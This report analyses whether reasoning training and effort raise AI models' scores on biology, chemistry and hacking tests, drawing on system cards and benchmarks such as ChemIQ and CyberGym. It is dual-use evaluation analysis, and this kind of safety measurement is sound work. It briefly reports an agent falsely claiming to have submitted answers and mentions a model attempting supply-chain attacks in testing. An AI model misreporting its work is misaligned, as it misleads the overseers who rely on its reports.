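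Two things weaken that conclusion. First, o3-mini reached the expert score of 38.4% on BioLP-Bench, which has a very similar task. Part of the difference between this result and OpenAI's may be due to the experts, who were graduate students for BioLP-Bench but already had PhDs for OpenAI's test. Second, a model that fails alone may still be useful to a person. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o working alone scored about 0% on long biological threat questions, only a month after reporting the large gains for novices using the same model. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking in between, but a person who breaks a problem up, asks follow-up questions and checks the answers can get more out of a model than a one-shot test does.

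People disagree about how much protection a lack of hands-on skill provides. Righetti gives the example of someone who has never used a pipette, who may measure tiny volumes wrongly or contaminate the tip, and would normally need months beside experienced scientists to improve. A reader who had learned to pipette as a high-school intern replied that this was weak protection, and thought it would not be hard to find people with radical beliefs and a science degree. These claims are compatible, because a lack of skill can stop nearly all complete novices while doing little to stop the much smaller group who have worked in a laboratory. OpenAI's definition of high risk already included people with only basic training.

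OpenAI soon became less confident about its models' limits. When it assessed o1-preview, it said that models "cannot replace" hands-on skills, but for o3-mini, four months later, it said that they "cannot yet replace" them. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published in late February, said that several biology tests placed the company's models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Outside experts who had used deep research still judged that it would not fully enable the average novice.

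### GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training

All the comparisons so far set a newer reasoning model against an older chat model. With GPT-4.5, we can examine the effect of making a model larger instead of adding reasoning. OpenAI (2025) built it by scaling up the stage of training that produces the base model, and it was the company's largest language model at the time. The table compares it with o1; o3-mini, a smaller and faster reasoning model; and deep research, an agent that OpenAI built on an early version of its reasoning model o3 and trained to browse the web.

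| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini | Deep research | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, one right option | About 41% | 56% | 59% | 53% | 55% | 40% on average |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge set | 67% | 72% | – | 68%* | 72% | 80% consensus |
| WMDP biology | – | 85% | 86% | 86% | 90% | – |
| BioLP-Bench | 17% | 29% | Above 29% | About 38% | Above 38% | 38% |
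| ProtocolQA, open-ended | – | 18% | 24% | 23% | 28% | 42% median, 54% consensus |
| University-level CTFs | 0% | 16% | About 20% | 21% | 55%† | – |
| Professional-level CTFs | 1% | 2% | – | 21% | 47%† | – |

\* Pre-mitigation version. † Without browsing. The other deep research scores are with browsing. A dash means that OpenAI's text gives no figure.

In the top three rows, GPT-4.5 matches or nearly matches the reasoning models. On virology it scored 15 points higher than GPT-4o and three points lower than o1. On tacit knowledge it tied with deep research, which scored 72% with browsing and 68% without. GPT-4.5 had apparently learned in training some of what deep research needed to look up. It also recalled more on PersonQA, a harmless test of public facts about people, where it answered 78% of questions correctly, compared with 55% for o1 and 22% for o3-mini.

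In the lower rows, by contrast, GPT-4.5 trailed on BioLP-Bench, on open-ended ProtocolQA and above all on professional hacking tasks, where it barely improved on GPT-4o. o3-mini could recall barely a fifth of the facts on PersonQA, far fewer than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model. Yet it found more faults in laboratory protocols and solved about ten times as many professional CTFs, so its advantage on these tests didn't come from a larger store of facts.

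Reasoning models also had an advantage in tests outside the table. OpenAI had GPT-4.5 answer long questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and the pre-mitigation version scored 59% on one stage, between 19% and 28% on three others and 0% on the last. The pre-mitigation version of deep research scored above 20% on all five, even without browsing. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of ordinary software repairs, GPT-4.5 solved 38% and deep research 68%, so the reasoning models' advantage on long tasks evidently extended beyond dangerous ones.

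SecureBio suspects that models answer many of the virology test's questions from memory. If so, larger models have an advantage because they tend to learn more facts in training, which could explain why a chat model still did well on a test about troubleshooting.

Test format may partly explain the pattern. The top three rows are all multiple-choice, while the rest require the model to produce an answer or a flag by itself, and a list of options may compensate for weaker reasoning in GPT-4.5. But options don't generally cancel the advantage of reasoning, since o1-preview beat GPT-4o by more than 17 points on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA. The kind of knowledge a test requires seems to matter more than its format. Settling the question would require running GPT-4.5 and o1 on both versions of the same questions, a comparison OpenAI's reports don't include.

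OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 medium for chemical and biological threats, the same as o1 and o3-mini, because all three could help experts with the operational planning of a known biological threat. OpenAI's reasoning models reached this rating first, but GPT-4.5 reached it without reasoning training within six months of o1-preview. Models with the same rating still differed in ability. OpenAI says that GPT-4.5 did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of its tests for dangerous capabilities. In hacking, the ratings do follow the scores. GPT-4.5 and o3-mini were both rated low, and deep research was the first model that OpenAI rated medium.

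### What else differed between the models

These models differed in more than size and reasoning. OpenAI trained each on a different mixture of data and filtered out some dangerous material, so one model may have been trained on more virology than another. It also trained GPT-4.5 partly on data derived from smaller models that it did not name. If some of those were reasoning models, GPT-4.5 may have learned some of their ways of reasoning, in which case the table would understate what reasoning training adds.

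Chance matters as well, because some of the sets are small. Suppose two models have true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on questions of a certain kind, and each answers $n$ such questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}},$$

and a difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be luck. For GPT-4.5 and o1 on the 108 open-ended ProtocolQA questions, the standard error is 5.5 points and the difference is 6 points, or about seven questions. The 10-point gap between GPT-4.5 and deep research is also slightly less than two standard errors. (Both models answered the same questions, which probably makes the true uncertainty somewhat smaller.) Two versions of o3-mini were nearly as far apart: the pre-mitigation version scored 18%, exactly the same as GPT-4.5, and the released version 23%. ProtocolQA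 alone is therefore weak evidence that o1 was better than GPT-4.5 at finding faults.

The same calculation supports some of the other comparisons. With 350 virology questions, GPT-4.5's 15-point lead over GPT-4o is about four standard errors, while its 3-point deficit against o1 is less than one. The 9-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3-mini on BioLP-Bench, which has 800 questions, is also about four. But those questions come from only 11 protocols, and a model that understands one protocol well will probably get many of the related questions right, so the evidence is weaker than four standard errors would normally be. OpenAI does not give the number of professional CTFs. If there were around 40, GPT-4.5 solved about one and o3-mini eight or nine, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance.

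The confidence intervals in OpenAI's reports don't resolve this objection. OpenAI says it calculated them by resampling a model's attempts at a fixed set of problems, so they show how much a score would vary if the same model retook the same test, not how much it would vary with different questions of the same kind. OpenAI also warns that the intervals can be too narrow for small problem sets.

The hacking scores are also hard to compare, because OpenAI changed the test between models. GPT-4o had 10 attempts at each task and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. For o3-mini, the limits were 12 attempts and 60 rounds, and OpenAI had repaired a few faulty tasks, less than a tenth of the set. Part of the rise from GPT-4o's 1% to o3-mini's 21% on professional tasks must come from these changes. GPT-4.5 and o3-mini both had 12 attempts at each task in the repaired set, so the gap between them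 is more reliable.

Browsing can raise a hacking score without any gain in skill. Deep research solved 91% of university-level CTFs and 70% of professional ones with web access, against 55% and 47% without it. But the tasks were public, and OpenAI found that the model had come across published solutions or hints in many attempts. Without those attempts, the success rate per attempt with browsing fell from 56.8% to 39% at university level and from 29.6% to 17.7% at professional level, and the remaining difference from the version without browsing was within the margin of error. The scores without browsing are therefore the better measure of skill, and even these are more than double o3-mini's. Browsing made much less difference on the biology tests, adding four points on tacit knowledge, three on WMDP biology and one on open-ended ProtocolQA, so it can't explain deep research's lead over GPT-4.5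 on ProtocolQA.

Some tests also left little room for higher scores. On WMDP biology, every model after GPT-4o in the table scored between 85% and 90%, and scores this close to the ceiling can make a weaker model look equal to a stronger one. GPT-4.5's 85% therefore doesn't prove that reasoning adds nothing to hazardous knowledge. OpenAI said that its long questions about biological threats were approaching saturation too.

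The tool that connects a model to a task can affect the results more than the choice of model. OpenAI tested whether agents could do routine jobs for a laboratory, such as downloading a public file or ordering from a supplier's website. With a browser built by an outside company, the older chat model GPT-4 Turbo placed the order in every run, while o1 never did. On the download task, one version of o1-preview always succeeded and another always failed. Each figure comes from only ten runs, and people who saw different parts of these results could have drawn opposite conclusions about whether reasoning helps.

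Nearly all of this evidence concerns biology and hacking. OpenAI also ran the chemistry part of WMDP and a test on the structures of organic molecules, but its reports omit those scores.

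## Chemistry and biology tests with reasoning turned up or down

OpenAI's results compare different models, so they cannot show how much of a gain came from reasoning. Many other comparisons have the same problem. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 61% of questions about laboratory protocols and GPT-5 answered 71%. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, but it is also newer and was trained differently, and either difference could explain the ten-point gap.

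A cleaner experiment runs one model at several levels of reasoning effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) does this to study what extra effort costs and achieves, keeping the tasks, prompts and any agent software the same. Because the model has the same knowledge in every run, any difference in its scores must come from the change in effort or from chance.

Turning a model's reasoning up or down measures the effect of thinking time but not of reasoning training, since the model has had that training at every setting. A model trained to think before answering may do worse than an ordinary chat model when it has to answer immediately, which would exaggerate the benefit of thinking. The amount of thinking can also vary at the same setting, so *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) records how many tokens each model used.

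### ChemIQ

The most detailed experiment of this kind is in chemistry. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) introduced ChemIQ, a set of 816 computer-generated questions about organic molecules. The questions give molecules as SMILES strings, which represent a molecule's structure as a line of text (ethanol is CCO). Some only require the model to read the structure, by counting the carbon atoms or finding the shortest path between two marked points. Others require it to write the molecule's systematic name, predict the product of a textbook reaction, or work out a structure from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data, which chemists use to identify compounds.

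The models had no tools. They had to write a short answer, so they couldn't eliminate options as they could on a multiple-choice test. On most questions, a guess would almost never be right.

| Model | Setting | Correct | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chat model | 6.9% | 33 |
| o3-mini | Low effort | 27.2% | 1,635 |
| o3-mini | Medium effort | 43.4% | 7,606 |
| o3-mini | High effort | 56.7% | 19,148 |
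| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Thinking off | 3.4% | 121 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Budget of 1,024 tokens | 20.8% | 1,356 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Budget of 8,192 | 32.2% | 9,904 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Budget of 24,576 | 35.0% | 11,550 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Budget of 128 | 12.6% | 219 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Budget of 1,024 | 19.0% | 905 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Budget of 2,048 | 25.7% | 1,886 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Budget of 4,096 | 37.9% | 4,536 |
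| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Budget of 8,192 | 54.8% | 12,009 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Budget of 24,576 | 55.5% | 12,906 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Budget of 32,768 | 55.5% | 13,283 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat model | 7.0% | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning model | 50.2% | 13,510 |

At their highest settings, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 answered 50% to 57% of the questions correctly, while the non-reasoning models answered 3% to 7% correctly. The comparison is a little unfair to the non-reasoning models because the prompts told every model to write only the answer. GPT-4o typically answered a counting question in two tokens, and it might have done better if allowed to show its working.

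The comparisons within one model are better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 3.4% with its thinking off to 35.0% with the largest budget, and o3-mini's score doubled between low and high effort. Chance can't explain gains of this size. Because o3-mini answered the same questions at each setting, we only need to look at questions where two settings gave different results. If $b$ questions were right only at the higher setting and $c$ only at the lower one, the gain measured in standard errors is about

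$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

o3-mini got 222 questions right at low effort and 354 at medium effort, so $b-c$ is 132. The sum $b+c$ can't exceed 222 + 354 = 576, which would mean that no question was right at both settings. Even then, $z$ would be 132/24, or 5.5. Runcie and colleagues used a test based on the same idea, McNemar's test.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score stopped rising at a budget of 8,192 tokens, but with four times that budget the model used only 11% more tokens. Up to that point, each doubling of the tokens it used had brought a larger gain than the last, from about 3 points per doubling between the two smallest budgets to about 12 between the budgets of 4,096 and 8,192. As Runcie and colleagues point out, the model didn't use the extra budget to reason for much longer, so the plateau doesn't show that more reasoning wouldn't have helped. o3-mini was still improving at its highest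 setting.

The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 shows how much the scoring method can matter. R1's output often didn't follow the required answer format, so it scored only 23.5% overall and 0% on the shortest-path questions. When Runcie and colleagues wrote a program to extract the intended answers, R1's score rose to 50.2%. R1's lead over V3 is therefore 17 points if the test is meant to measure both chemistry and instruction-following, or 43 points if it is meant to measure chemistry alone. The larger figure is the better measure of competence in chemistry, but it still compares two separate products rather than one model with reasoning turned up or down.

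### Which chemistry tasks gain most

The average hides large differences between tasks. The table gives o3-mini's results, with GPT-4o's for comparison. Where ChemIQ has two versions of a task, such as one with SMILES strings in standard order and one in random order, the table combines them. The last column gives the net share of o3-mini's low-effort errors that disappeared at high effort. This measure is fairer than the gain in points to tasks that started near 100%.

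| Task (number of questions) | GPT-4o | Low | Medium | High | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating a molecule's score from others (40) | 8% | 70% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Counting rings (48) | 46% | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Counting carbon atoms (50) | 4% | 70% | 80% | 92% | 73% |
| Structure from NMR, small molecules (46) | 20% | 35% | 65% | 74% | 60% |
| Shortest path between two points (108) | 8% | 32% | 54% | 72% | 59% |
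| Matching atoms between two strings (184) | 0% | 9% | 33% | 56% | 52% |
| Predicting the product of a reaction (90) | 12% | 34% | 50% | 60% | 39% |
| Writing the systematic name (200) | 0% | 9% | 16% | 29% | 21% |
| Structure from NMR, larger molecules (50) | 0% | 2% | 2% | 6% | 4% |

Scores rose by the most percentage points on the atom-matching task, from 9% to 56%. This task requires almost no chemical knowledge, but the model has to recognise the same molecule written in two ways and keep careful track as it pairs up every atom. The calculation task is a system of equations about molecules, and o3-mini had almost mastered it by medium reasoning effort. Both results fit the prediction that reasoning helps most when the question contains everything the model needs.

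Naming and reaction prediction depend more on learned rules, and high effort removed a smaller share of the errors. Runcie and colleagues ran an extra test that suggests why, asking for the names of various ring structures with three halogen atoms attached. On benzene, a single ring, o3-mini rose from 80% at low effort to 100% at high effort. On naphthalene, which has two fused rings, it rose only from 20% to 40%, although it used about 17 times as many tokens. Runcie and colleagues suggest that fused rings are harder to read from SMILES or that their numbering rules are more complex. The model may also not have fully learned those rules, in which case more thinking could help little, as the information bound would predict. Each percentage is based on only 20 molecules.

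The last row is harder to explain by the split between inference and recall. Working out a larger molecule from several kinds of NMR data is mostly inference, yet o3-mini barely improved. At high effort it returned no answer to nine of the 50 questions, perhaps because it ran out of space. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 0% to 20% on the same questions as its thinking budget grew, and one of the structures it solved had 25 atoms, not counting hydrogen. More thinking time can therefore help with this task, but a long chain of inferences may also need a stronger model.

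The models also relied partly on shortcuts. At high effort, o3-mini found the shortest path in 89% of molecules written in the standard order but only 56% of those written in a random order, although the structures were equally complex. In the standard order, a symbol's position in the string often reveals the answer.

Reasoning models show a much smaller advantage on tests of general chemical knowledge than on ChemIQ. On ChemBench, which has 2,634 mostly multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored 61% and o1 scored 64%. Runcie and colleagues also cite a study that found no difference between o1 and o3-mini at medium and high effort on a smaller version of the test. The multiple-choice format can hide differences in reasoning, and 1,000 of the questions concern medicinal chemists' preferences, which a model can't work out by reasoning. But the contrast with ChemIQ is what we would expect if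 reasoning helps much less with questions that test knowledge than with those that require inference.

### A check on molecules the models had not practised

ChemIQ is a fairly small test, and the models tested on it date from 2024 and 2025. In *MolecularIQ*, Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026) consider many ChemIQ questions little more than checks that a model can read SMILES, and report that models have since saturated them. Their own test has 5,111 questions on 849 molecules, none of which appear in ChemIQ. A program computes the correct answers from the structure, so the scores don't depend on a human or AI judge. They tested 38 open-weight models, including OpenAI's two gpt-oss models at medium and high effort.

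| Model | Effort | Overall | Counting features | Locating features | Building a molecule to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Medium | 27.2% | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | High | 35.7% | 39.1% | 32.7% | 35.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medium | 26.5% | 29.1% | 22.3% | 28.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | High | 47.5% | 46.8% | 42.5% | 53.7% |

Higher reasoning effort helped on every kind of task. The larger model was no better than the smaller one at medium effort but 12 points better at high effort, so it gained more from the extra reasoning. At high effort it also scored highest of the 38 models, ahead of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 37.1%.

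A model might count the rings in a molecule correctly by guessing a typical number, but it can't easily guess which atoms belong to them. Both models improved about as much at locating features as at counting them, which suggests that the extra thinking helped them read the structure and not just guess better.

Even so, every model failed more than 1,000 of the questions. Bartmann and colleagues examined 300 pieces of written reasoning from such failures. The models could usually read the string and follow the rings, but they had trouble recognising chemical groups, describing the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms and keeping track of constraints. These problems include both gaps in chemical knowledge and failures of reasoning. Wrong answers also tended to be longer than right ones, perhaps because models write more when they struggle, as on the counting tasks described earlier.

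### From reading molecules to making them

Beyond reading a structure, more reasoning may not help with planning chemical work. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026), an agent called Sara had to find good conditions for a common laboratory reaction. It proposed conditions, received the result and used a statistical model to help choose the next ones. Changing the underlying model's thinking from off to high made little difference to the outcome, and Sara did slightly better early in the search with thinking off. The problem description already indicated the right range of conditions, and extra thinking sometimes led the agent to doubt that guidance.

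This counterexample is weaker than it first appears, because Sara had to give a reason before every proposal, so it did some reasoning even with thinking off. The statistical model also handled part of the task that reasoning might otherwise handle. Still, the result suggests that longer thinking may add little to a planning task with good clues and feedback.

ChemIQ and MolecularIQ provide even weaker evidence about weapons. Most of ChemIQ's molecules come from a public collection of drug-like compounds, its reactions are at undergraduate level, and its NMR data are simulated. No question involves a hazardous agent, acquiring materials or carrying out a synthesis in a laboratory. Nobody has used these tests to measure how skill at reading molecules translates into helping someone make a weapon.

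The direct uplift from these skills is probably also small, because ordinary chemistry software can already solve MolecularIQ's tasks exactly. Whether a model that reads structures reliably can also reason about less routine problems matters more. Runcie and colleagues consider this a serious concern. They warn that the advances behind their results could make it easier for non-experts to produce chemical threats, and say that safety assessments have concentrated on biology.

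### Controlled comparisons in biology

Developers and governments have tested models on many biological tasks, but experiments that vary reasoning effort are hard to find, especially for protocol design and troubleshooting.

*PhageBench* (2026) comes close, though it tests models on the raw genomes of phages (viruses that infect bacteria), not on protocols. Models answered either directly or after being prompted to write a chain of thought. Most did better with the chain of thought, but some did worse on particular tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, became less accurate at predicting a phage's host. According to *PhageBench*, this is probably because the model's immediate pattern recognition was more reliable than its written reasoning.

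*SciResearch-Eval* (2026) is more relevant to laboratory troubleshooting because it tests diagnosis, which is the core of that work. Agents run simulated experiments, and part of the challenge is to notice when their working explanation is missing something important. Anthropic's Opus named the missing mechanism in 35% of runs at its default effort, 65% at high effort and 92% to 93% at its two highest settings. Effort made a larger difference here than almost anywhere in ChemIQ. The experiments were simulated, though, so an agent couldn't spill a sample or misread a gel.

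Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemma and Meta's Muse showed no detectable improvement in their numerical predictions at their highest reasoning settings, although each had only one run per task. OpenAI's Astra succeeded at its default effort by designing experiments whose results the simulator could explain, whereas Opus at maximum effort worked out which of its existing data to trust. *SciResearch-Eval* concludes that longer reasoning was necessary for Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models but is not enough in general.

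Maximum effort also caused a new kind of failure, in which Opus used up its token budget without submitting an answer. This happened in 33 of 198 runs, because the agent had to process its earlier reasoning again at every turn. In 16 of those runs, its output contained a false statement that it had submitted an answer. A tester who looked only at the final scores might conclude that too much reasoning had made the model worse at diagnosis, when in most cases it had run out of tokens. The second-highest setting gave equally good results at half the cost.

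### Protocols and the comparison with experts

The most extensive public comparison between models and human experts on laboratory protocols is in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The institute had models write detailed protocols for biological procedures that have both legitimate and harmful uses. AI judges scored each protocol out of ten, and a score below five meant it lacked at least one essential component. The institute also tested some protocols in a laboratory to check the scoring.

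Models first produced protocols that met this standard in late 2024. By 2025, according to the institute, they outperformed experts with PhDs at writing protocols and took seconds to write what takes an expert several hours.

A model first outscored the experts on troubleshooting questions in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every frontier model the institute tested could do so. The experts scored 44% on the biology questions. The best models scored almost 90% higher in relative terms, or a little over 80%. Models did not match experts on questions that included a photograph, such as an image of bacterial colonies, until mid-2025.

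These dates suggest that reasoning was not essential for beating experts at troubleshooting. The first model to beat them was presumably a chat model, because o1-preview had not yet come out. The first adequate protocols appeared at about the same time as the first reasoning models, and writing a long protocol requires more planning than answering a single troubleshooting question. But the institute compared successive models and did not vary reasoning effort, so the timing might be a coincidence. The institute believes better reasoning and better agent software probably reinforced each other.

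The scores also depend on AI judges, and the institute says that checking their reliability remains a significant part of its work. The expert baseline of 44% is another reason for caution, because either the questions are very hard or the marking scheme requires details that a competent scientist would leave out of a written answer. In the second case, a model that writes long, thorough answers will have an advantage that might not matter in the lab.

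*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a later test, drew 149 tasks from the differences between published protocols and the versions that scientists had adapted for their own experiments. A model receives the original protocol and a plain-language question, such as how to adapt a procedure for a new purpose, and has to anticipate how a change will affect later steps. Nine models took the test with internet access at their highest reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%.

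At maximum effort, the models were comparatively good at reasoning from experimental evidence to a conclusion. They did worse when a task required tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would consider most likely to work. This is close to the predicted split between inference and know-how. However, Sivakumar and colleagues call their analysis of the failures heuristic, and without results at lower effort, we can't tell whether thinking had improved performance on the know-how tasks as much as on the others.

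Repeated attempts helped too. If someone could always pick out the best of ten answers, Claude Opus 5 would gain about 40% of the credit it had missed, raising its score to roughly 75%. The three GPT-5.6 models would gain only about a fifth of the credit they had missed. In practice, these gains depend on whether someone can recognise the best answer.

### Separating inference from memory

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes TroubleshootingBench, which the company built to stop models from answering troubleshooting questions from memory. Scientists with PhDs wrote down protocols they had used themselves and that were not available online. If they had adapted a protocol from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. They then introduced errors and described the failed result, and the model had to find the cause.

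Twelve other experts took the test, and the expert at the 80th percentile scored only 36.4%. Of the models OpenAI had tested by August 2025, the reasoning model o3 scored highest. Since o3 could not have memorised these protocols, some of its success must have come from applying general knowledge to a new case. But it may also have recalled reading about the same kind of mistake in a different procedure.

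SecureBio found similar evidence when it tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its experts gave the model a set of samples and a research aim and asked it to plan a series of experiments. The plan largely matched a study that scientists had carried out but not yet published. This is only one example, and an experienced biologist might well have proposed the same experiments, but the model can't have copied the plan from the study.

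Some tasks depend more on finding the right document than on memory or inference. For the harder version of LAB-Bench, Laurent and colleagues wrote 125 new protocol questions, with longer procedures and sometimes with the error hidden in a PDF. Across the whole benchmark, performance fell most when a model had to find the right source and then the right figure or table within it. Search tools helped models find papers but helped much less with extracting data from specialised databases. Laurent and colleagues conclude that better reasoning alone will not be enough for such work. A reasoning model could therefore plan an experiment well but still fail because it never found a value the plan required.

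### Recent scores on biology tests

SecureBio ran the GPT-5.5 checkpoint at its "xhigh" reasoning setting on four written tests. It scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), more than double the experts' average and higher than any model SecureBio had tested before. It scored 56.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), a similar test of routine molecular biology, and 64.7% on a test about pathogens of particular concern. It outscored every expert test-taker on both of these tests.

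The fourth test, World Class Bio, covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The model scored 53.2%, slightly below what GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored on the questions they agreed to answer. If newer reasoning models were improving faster at troubleshooting than at rare knowledge, that would fit the split between inference and recall. But this comparison can't settle the matter, because World Class Bio also includes questions on experimental design and the models differ in too many ways.

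Several open-weight models now have similar scores. Reflection AI ran 13 open-weight models on MBCT at their highest reasoning settings. Kimi K3 scored 59.3%, Qwen 3.8 Max 59% and Reflection AI's own Beam 48.5%. SecureBio puts the median expert's score below 33%, even on questions matched to each person's speciality.

Testers use the highest reasoning settings to measure the most a model can do, which is sensible for a safety assessment. As a result, the best recent biology scores have no low-effort score from the same model for comparison. Rerunning VCT and MBCT at low effort would show how much of the model's lead over experts depends on long reasoning.

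## Hacking tests with reasoning and compute budgets varied

Hacking is easier to experiment on than biology, because a program can check within seconds whether an attack worked. Testers can therefore run the same model on the same tasks many times and change one thing at a time. Some make the model think more before each action, while others let it take more actions. Both changes use more tokens, but only extra thinking is reasoning in the strict sense. Extra actions let the model learn from the system it is attacking.

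### Reproducing known flaws

The best test of extra thinking is *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which uses 1,507 flaws that Google's automated testing service had found in 188 open-source projects. Each is a memory-safety flaw or something similar, such as the program reading or writing memory it shouldn't touch, and the developers had already released a fix. In the standard task, an agent receives the source code from before the fix and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. It has to write an input file that makes the program crash because of that flaw.

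The median project has about 390,000 lines of code, so much of the work is finding the flawed code and working out how an input could reach it. The agent can run the program on a file, see whether the program crashes, and revise the file. Wang and colleagues then test the file on the program from before and after the flaw was fixed. The file passes if it crashes only the unfixed version. Earlier research they cite found that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

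On a random subset of 300 tasks, the team ran four models with little or no thinking and then with more. GPT-5 solved 23 tasks (7.7%) at minimal effort and 66 (22.0%) at high effort. Even if no task was solved at both settings, this gain is about 4.6 standard errors by the formula used above for ChemIQ, so luck is very unlikely to explain it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and the open-weight model Qwen3-235B-A22B improved only modestly. All runs had the same limit of 100 steps, so the models could think more at each step but were not allowed more steps.

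The three other models may have gained less because their token limits were low. Wang and colleagues gave the two Claude models a thinking budget of 2,048 tokens and limited each Claude or Qwen response to 4,096 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on ChemIQ more than doubled when its budget rose from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, so a larger budget might have helped these models too.

GPT-5 also had more to gain, because it did badly without thinking. At minimal effort it solved 117 of the 1,507 tasks, fewer than the 141 solved by GPT-4.1, an older chat model. Its score nearly tripled at high effort, but was still only about four percentage points above Claude Sonnet 4's 17.9% on the full set with thinking off. Part of the increase probably reflects how poorly a model trained to reason performs when it can't.

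Reasoning training did not guarantee a good score either. OpenAI's o4-mini, whose reasoning cannot be turned off, solved about 2.5% of the full set at medium effort. It often asked the user to confirm its plan and then ended the run, so its score is a poor measure of its skill at finding flaws. Different instructions might have prevented these early endings.

Wang and colleagues also had two models search 431 projects for unreported flaws (zero-days). GPT-4.1 found 7 and GPT-5 at high effort found 22, with 4 in common. The models differ in more than reasoning, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that models with higher CyberGym scores also find more unreported flaws in real software.

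### Current scores and what they count

Scores on CyberGym have since risen from 22% to about 85%. Tech Jack Solutions, which compiled published results, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 51%. It lists Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic tested in April 2026, at 83.1% with one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks. It warns against comparing these figures with the 2025 results on 300 tasks. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) analyses a run in which GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reached 85.3% on the full set.

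Ding and Wu examined whether a pass meant that the agent had reproduced the right flaw. They checked whether each task's description, fix and "fixed" version of the program all concerned the flaw in its crash report. A language model labelled every task twice, and human experts settled the 107 disagreements. A blind review of 90 other tasks then changed two labels.

The audit found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks, or 22.4%. In 205 of these, the supposedly fixed program still contained a flaw that fitted the description. An agent could follow the description exactly and still fail, because its file would crash both versions. In another 110, the description and the fix both pointed to a different flaw from the one in the crash report.

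Ding and Wu then examined the file that GLM-5.3 submitted for each task. The model ran at maximum reasoning effort with up to four hours per task and no token limit, and 1,286 of its files passed. They judged that 89 of these triggered a flaw other than the intended one and that the evidence for 10 more was insufficient. Counting these 99 as failures lowers the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%. Most of the verdicts came from automatic matching of crash reports or from a language model, and nobody has independently checked them.

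The audit changes the result for GPT-5 only slightly. If the same share of its passes were invalid at both settings, its gain from high effort would shrink from 14.3 points to about 13.2. The stricter score may be too strict for judging misuse, because an attacker rarely cares which flaw an input triggers, and a file that triggers the wrong one still crashes a real program.

Crashing a program does not by itself give an attacker access, and testers have moved on to harder tasks as models near the maximum score on older ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that several benchmarks used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to their maximum score, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. The harder tests may also stop separating models, since GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public ExploitBench,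 according to Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

A successor to CyberGym still leaves some room at the top. For Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), agents have to find and trigger newer flaws without any description, and in a separate set of tasks they have to repair one. On 5 November 2026 the best model, Wonder, scored 80% and GPT-6 Sol 78%. GPT-6 Sol used an average of 3.5 million tokens per task. Another model, Inkling 2 Small, used 38 million and scored 73%, so the number of tokens says little about which of two models is better. (Vals AI counts refusals as failures, which may explain why GPT-6 Astra scored only 41%.)

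### Success rates at larger token budgets

Wang and colleagues considered 100 steps a sensible limit. In their runs with Claude Sonnet 4, most successes came between steps 20 and 80, and nearly half of all runs got close to the limit without success. The limit was probably reasonable for models from the first half of 2025, but newer models make better use of long runs.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments that the institute ran alongside Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. They tested models released in or before November 2025 on private hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed an agent's earlier work so the agent could continue once its context window was full.

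Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allow. In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, the models needed the budget raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens to succeed.

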